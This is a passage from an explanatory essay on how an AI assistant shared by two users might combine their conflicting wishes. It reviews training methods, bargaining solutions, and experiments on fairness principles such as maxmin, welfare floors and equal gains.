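During training, the share of discussions that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. GPT-5.2 judged the trained model better at resolving conflicts than the original in 57% or 63% of comparisons, depending on how the models generated text. The improvement seems to require more than the Collective Agency objective, because a model trained for that objective without negotiating beat the original at resolving conflicts in only about 40% of comparisons. But Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't test separately whether the discussion, the opposing roles or the dilemmas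 caused the improvement.

This method doesn't compute a bargaining solution, because neither side has its own utility and the score for failing to agree isn't what either side would get without an agreement. If one copy represented Ana and the other Ben, they could agree on plan A every weekend and still get the top score if the judge rated the final text highly. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quick agreement may be premature compromise, and that measuring how well the result satisfies each side would be a better test. To turn the method into bargaining, developers would have to reward each copy for how much its own side gained compared with what that side would get without an agreement.

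In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) treat helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as players in a cooperative game. They argue that training on several objectives can get stuck at a poor compromise, because every step toward a better one makes some objective temporarily worse. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, ignores most of an objective's loss if the others gain enough.

At each step, the algorithm estimates every objective's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse than expected the model's choice was for that objective. Ordinary training on a weighted sum adds up the weighted advantages. This algorithm first multiplies any negative advantage by a number between 0 and 1. That number gets closer to 0 as the combined advantage of the other objectives grows.

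In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the method averaged 7.49 out of 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by another language model. The best competing method for balancing the two averaged 7.03. A drop in performance on one objective harms nobody if it occurs only during training and the final model is better on every objective.

This method doesn't compute a bargaining solution either, because it has no disagreement point and its underlying objective is a weighted sum. Using it to balance people instead of qualities would also be risky. Suppose the assistant currently plans C every weekend, Ana and Ben have equal weight, and the algorithm almost completely ignores losses, as it would at the settings that worked best in the experiments.

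| Change from plan C | Ana's advantage | Ben's advantage | Ordinary weighted score | Score after ignoring the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To plan A | +4 | −3 | +0.5 | +2 |
| To plan B | −6 | +1 | −2.5 | +0.5 |

Both changes now look like improvements, including a switch to plan B in which Ana loses 6 and Ben gains 1. With only two people, a gain to one can excuse a loss to the other. Tan and colleagues prove that this leniency fades as training settles, but only if the rest of the coalition eventually has nothing left to gain. That would not happen with Ana and Ben, because each could always gain at the other's expense.

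## Which rule do people choose for themselves?

In the experiments on training assistants, researchers or developers chose the rule for combining people's wishes. Other researchers have let people choose a rule themselves, observed what they agreed to when they bargained, or asked them to judge recommendations made for a group. The results depend heavily on which options people have.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

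Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people in the United Kingdom to choose the principle an AI assistant would follow. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields. Some fields had many trees and others few, and a bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus. The other three players were computer programs, although in four of the studies the researchers presented them as people. The participant then chose one of two principles for the assistant. Under the first, a version of the utilitarian sum, it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields of players who were already doing well. Under the second, a version of maxmin, it would help the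 players who were "most disadvantaged".

Half the participants chose a principle before they knew which field they would get, as if behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. The others already knew. The table compares the two groups' odds of choosing the principle of helping the worst-off, meaning the number who chose it divided by the number who didn't.

| Study | People recruited | Version of the game | Odds behind the veil, relative to those who knew |
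|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, repeated | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Played live on screen | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference |

The two largest studies suggest that the effect is real but much smaller than it first appeared. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) describes a chart in which almost 75% of people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, and almost 25% of those who knew their field did. But it also describes the second bar as about half the height of the first, so the 25% may be too low.

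After the harvest, the researchers asked people why they had chosen their principle. In four of the five studies, those who had chosen behind the veil mentioned fairness or equality more often than those who had not. One wrote that they didn't know which field was coming, so "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for less than 3%.

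Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness, and not only about protecting themselves from a bad field. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look. People gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to call that choice fair. In the fourth study, people behind the veil still favoured the worst-off even though no other human could benefit. The effect also disappeared when the principles had neutral labels, so the word "disadvantaged" may partly explain it.

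The researchers also tested whether people would stand by their choice. They assigned everyone a new field at random and asked which principle they would want in a hypothetical next round. The most informative answers came from people whose first choice had helped them but would not help them in the new field. In the second study, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of people who chose behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30% of people who had known their field. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, 29% and 33% kept it, respectively. No money depended on these answers, so people could appear consistent without losing any. The fourth and fifth studies found no clear difference between people who had chosen behind the veil and those who hadn't.

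Participants had only two principles to choose from. They couldn't choose a bargaining solution, or the largest harvest that still gave everyone a decent minimum.

### When people can choose a floor

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, gave people more options. They ran 98 experiments with groups of five students at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. In most of the experiments, the group chose a principle for distributing income, and that principle then governed what the students earned. In some others, the researchers imposed one. The researchers described four:

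- the highest possible minimum income, which is maxmin
- the highest average income
- the highest average, provided nobody falls below a floor that the group sets
- the highest average, provided the gap between the richest and the poorest stays within a limit that the group sets

Students could also propose their own principles. They had to pass a test on what the four principles meant before they discussed the choice, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. Nobody knew which income they would get, because it depended on a random draw in most versions and on a task they hadn't seen yet in the others.

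Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, about 78% chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average without a floor, and one chose maxmin. Most versions required a unanimous decision, and every group reached one except seven in Poland, where the researchers ended the discussion after five minutes.

One practice problem shows why a floor was attractive. The averages in the table are calculated as if the five income classes in each distribution were equally large.

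| Principle | Highest income | Lowest income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | $32,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| Highest average with a floor of $14,000 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| Maxmin | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

The floor raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400. Maxmin raises the lowest income by another $1,000 but lowers the average by a further $3,000.

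In the discussions, students worried about people going hungry, but also about weakening the incentive to work and limiting what they might earn. One liked the floor because "you're not going to walk away empty". The groups disagreed about how high the floor should be. The average in North America was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, close to the poverty line in the experiment, while in Poland it was about $19,700.

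This principle is the welfare floor that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose for AI systems. With a floor of 3 for each person, Ana and Ben's assistant would plan C every weekend. But the students' floors were in dollars, whereas setting a floor of 3 for both Ana and Ben requires comparing Ana's welfare with Ben's.

The two studies offered people different principles to choose from, which is probably the main reason maxmin did so much better in the harvesting game. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, people who wanted a guaranteed minimum could choose one, but in the game they could protect the worst-off only by choosing the principle closest to maxmin. The same person could therefore reject maxmin in one study and choose it in the other. Weidinger and colleagues themselves suggest testing principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with a high total.

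The source of the inequality may matter too. In the harvesting game, people had rich or poor fields purely by luck, and the assistant's help took nothing from anyone else's harvest. The students were discussing incomes, so they thought about effort and taxes. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, review many surveys and experiments and find that people care a great deal about whether a difference comes from luck or effort. The harvesting game is closer to a shared assistant in this respect, since Ben did nothing to deserve tastes that are harder to combine with Ana's. But a designer, like the students, can choose from more rules than the game offered, so the large vote in the game for helping the worst-off is a poor argument for choosing maxmin over a floor.

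A more recent survey also points to a rule between the sum and maxmin. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 people chosen to reflect the UK population by age, sex and party. Participants chose between gambles over their own lives, and between societies with different levels of life satisfaction, without knowing their own place in them. Most gave more weight to improvements at the bottom of the scale than a plain average would, and they disliked inequality between people more than risk to themselves, regardless of their political views.

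Not everyone is an egalitarian. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, many people reject even the *transfer principle*, which holds that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if the total stays the same and the two don't swap places. People also choose differently behind a veil of ignorance than as a social planner deciding for others. The difference matters because the designer of an assistant is in the planner's position.

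### What people agree to when they bargain

When people know their own position and negotiate, they often settle on equal gains, even where the Nash solution would be unequal. Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello tested this in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* (2021) with 150 students at the University of California, Irvine. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer and a seller had two minutes to agree on how much of a good the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. If they didn't agree, both got nothing.

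The researchers varied how many tokens the buyer had. A buyer with 315 could afford any sensible deal, and in that case every bargaining rule in the table below predicts an equal split. A buyer with only 60 or 30 soon has no tokens left to compensate the seller. The pair can then change only the quantity, and over the relevant range an extra unit benefits the buyer more than it costs the seller. Nash's rule therefore selects a larger quantity, which gives the buyer most of the gains, while the egalitarian solution selects the quantity at which both gain the same amount.

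The table shows the buyer's share of the total gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky predictions aren't in the paper but follow from its formulas.

| Buyer's tokens | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 64% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 74% | 76% | 50% | 52% |

The students stayed close to equal gains even when this lowered their combined gain. With 30 tokens, pairs who reached an agreement gained a combined 53 points on average, 28% less than the 74 they would have gained under Nash's rule.

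This experiment supports Kalai's egalitarian solution. Steinerberger cites it as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but that solution's prediction is even further than Nash's from what the students did.

However, the experiment made equality unusually easy to see, because the screen showed what each proposal was worth to both people in points that converted to money at the same rate. Ana and Ben have no such display or common unit, so they can't tell when their gains are equal. The result is a good reason to expect people to want equal gains when an assistant divides money or chores, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would divide weekends.

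Duffy and colleagues also review earlier experiments, whose results favour different solutions. Some experiments from the 1970s found agreements closer to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. More recent studies often find equal splits, even when failing to agree would hurt one person much more than the other, so the disagreement point matters less than Nash's theory predicts. But when an equal split would lower the total, a substantial proportion of people accept an unequal one.

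When one person has a good alternative to the deal, people tend to split equally unless an equal share would leave that person with less than the alternative. In that case, the person gets exactly what the alternative was worth. A designer who treats Ana's alternative as a minimum, rather than as the point from which to measure her gains, follows a similar principle.

### Recommendations for groups

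Designers of *group recommenders*, which choose things like restaurants or music for several people at once, faced this choice long before language models. *Recent Developments in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes several of their rules. Averaging the group's ratings corresponds to the utilitarian sum. "Least misery" uses only the lowest rating in the group, so it is maxmin. "Average without misery" adds a threshold for low ratings, much like a floor. Designers can also multiply the ratings, as Nash social welfare does with utilities.

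Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, studied how people judge the results of such rules. They showed 284 people tables of restaurant ratings from fictional groups of five. In some groups everyone had similar tastes, in others everyone differed, and the rest had either one dissenter or two opposing camps. Each participant saw a recommendation for each of four groups and rated how fair it was, how satisfied the members would be and whether they would agree on it.

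The researchers compared six fixed rules, including the sum, least misery and taking turns, with a system that switched between them. For each group, a language model trained on 288 people's judgements from an earlier study predicted which rule's recommendation people would rate highest. The switching system got the best average rating for agreement. It was also rated best for satisfaction, according to the paper's abstract, or for fairness, according to the introduction. How well it did depended on how the group was divided, which suggests that people don't want the same rule for every group. The comparison didn't include a multiplicative rule, so it doesn't show how people would judge Nash social welfare. The participants were also outsiders who wouldn't be eating at the restaurant.

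Language models can now make such recommendations without anyone specifying a rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) treats the choice of rule as a question of authority. Two people may tell an assistant everything they want without telling it how to combine their wishes. If Ana and Ben's assistant can't mix plans, adding up utilities selects plan A and least misery selects plan C. An assistant that picks one of these rules without telling them also settles their disagreement.

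There is little direct evidence about which rule people would want a shared AI assistant to use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that many of people's wishes for AI come with conditions. For example, people may want an AI to do something only if a user requests it. The paper argues that averaging simple comparisons loses these conditions and can drown out people who dislike what the majority accepts. This is a reason to distrust averaging, but it doesn't show which rule people would choose instead.

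### Does popularity justify a rule?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer believe that a fair rule is one people would agree on if they reasoned impartially, and that experiments like theirs can help to show what that rule is. Rawls and Harsanyi each tried to work out on his own what impartial people would choose, and they reached opposite conclusions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought it better to create roughly impartial conditions and observe what groups decide.

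Agreement would mean little if it only reflected the students' backgrounds. Polish and North American students differed in age, ambitions and attitudes to luck. Under the same experimental conditions, however, 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor. This makes it less likely that the result comes from one country's politics, although all the participants were university students.

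"Impartial conditions" can mean many things, and the rule people choose depends on the details. People choose differently behind a veil than as planners, and neutral labels removed the veil's effect in the harvesting game. To decide which set-up should count morally, we need an argument about what impartiality requires, and collecting more votes can't settle that. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their results can't establish which principle is right.

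Schokkaert and Tarroux take a more modest position, which seems the most reasonable. Majority support doesn't make a rule just, but a rule that most people reject is hard to put into practice. They add that ordinary people's judgements are useful evidence in moral reasoning, because philosophers and economists otherwise rely on their own intuitions and, as well-paid professors, may share the same biases. If nearly everyone rejects maxmin when they can choose a floor instead, its defenders should at least explain what those people have missed.

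How much acceptance matters also depends on what the assistant does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in high-stakes settings, the people affected or a legitimate institution may need a say in the rule. For weekend plans, it may be enough that the users are content.

But asking Ana and Ben to choose their own rule might not help, because they already know their tastes. Ana would vote for the utilitarian sum and Ben for the egalitarian solution, so they would disagree about rules as they do about weekends. A survey in which most people favoured a floor wouldn't settle the matter either, since it gives the person who loses by that rule no reason to accept it. If Ana and Ben agreed to a rule before they knew which decisions it would cover, the assistant could justify the rule by their consent, which is a better reason than its popularity with strangers.
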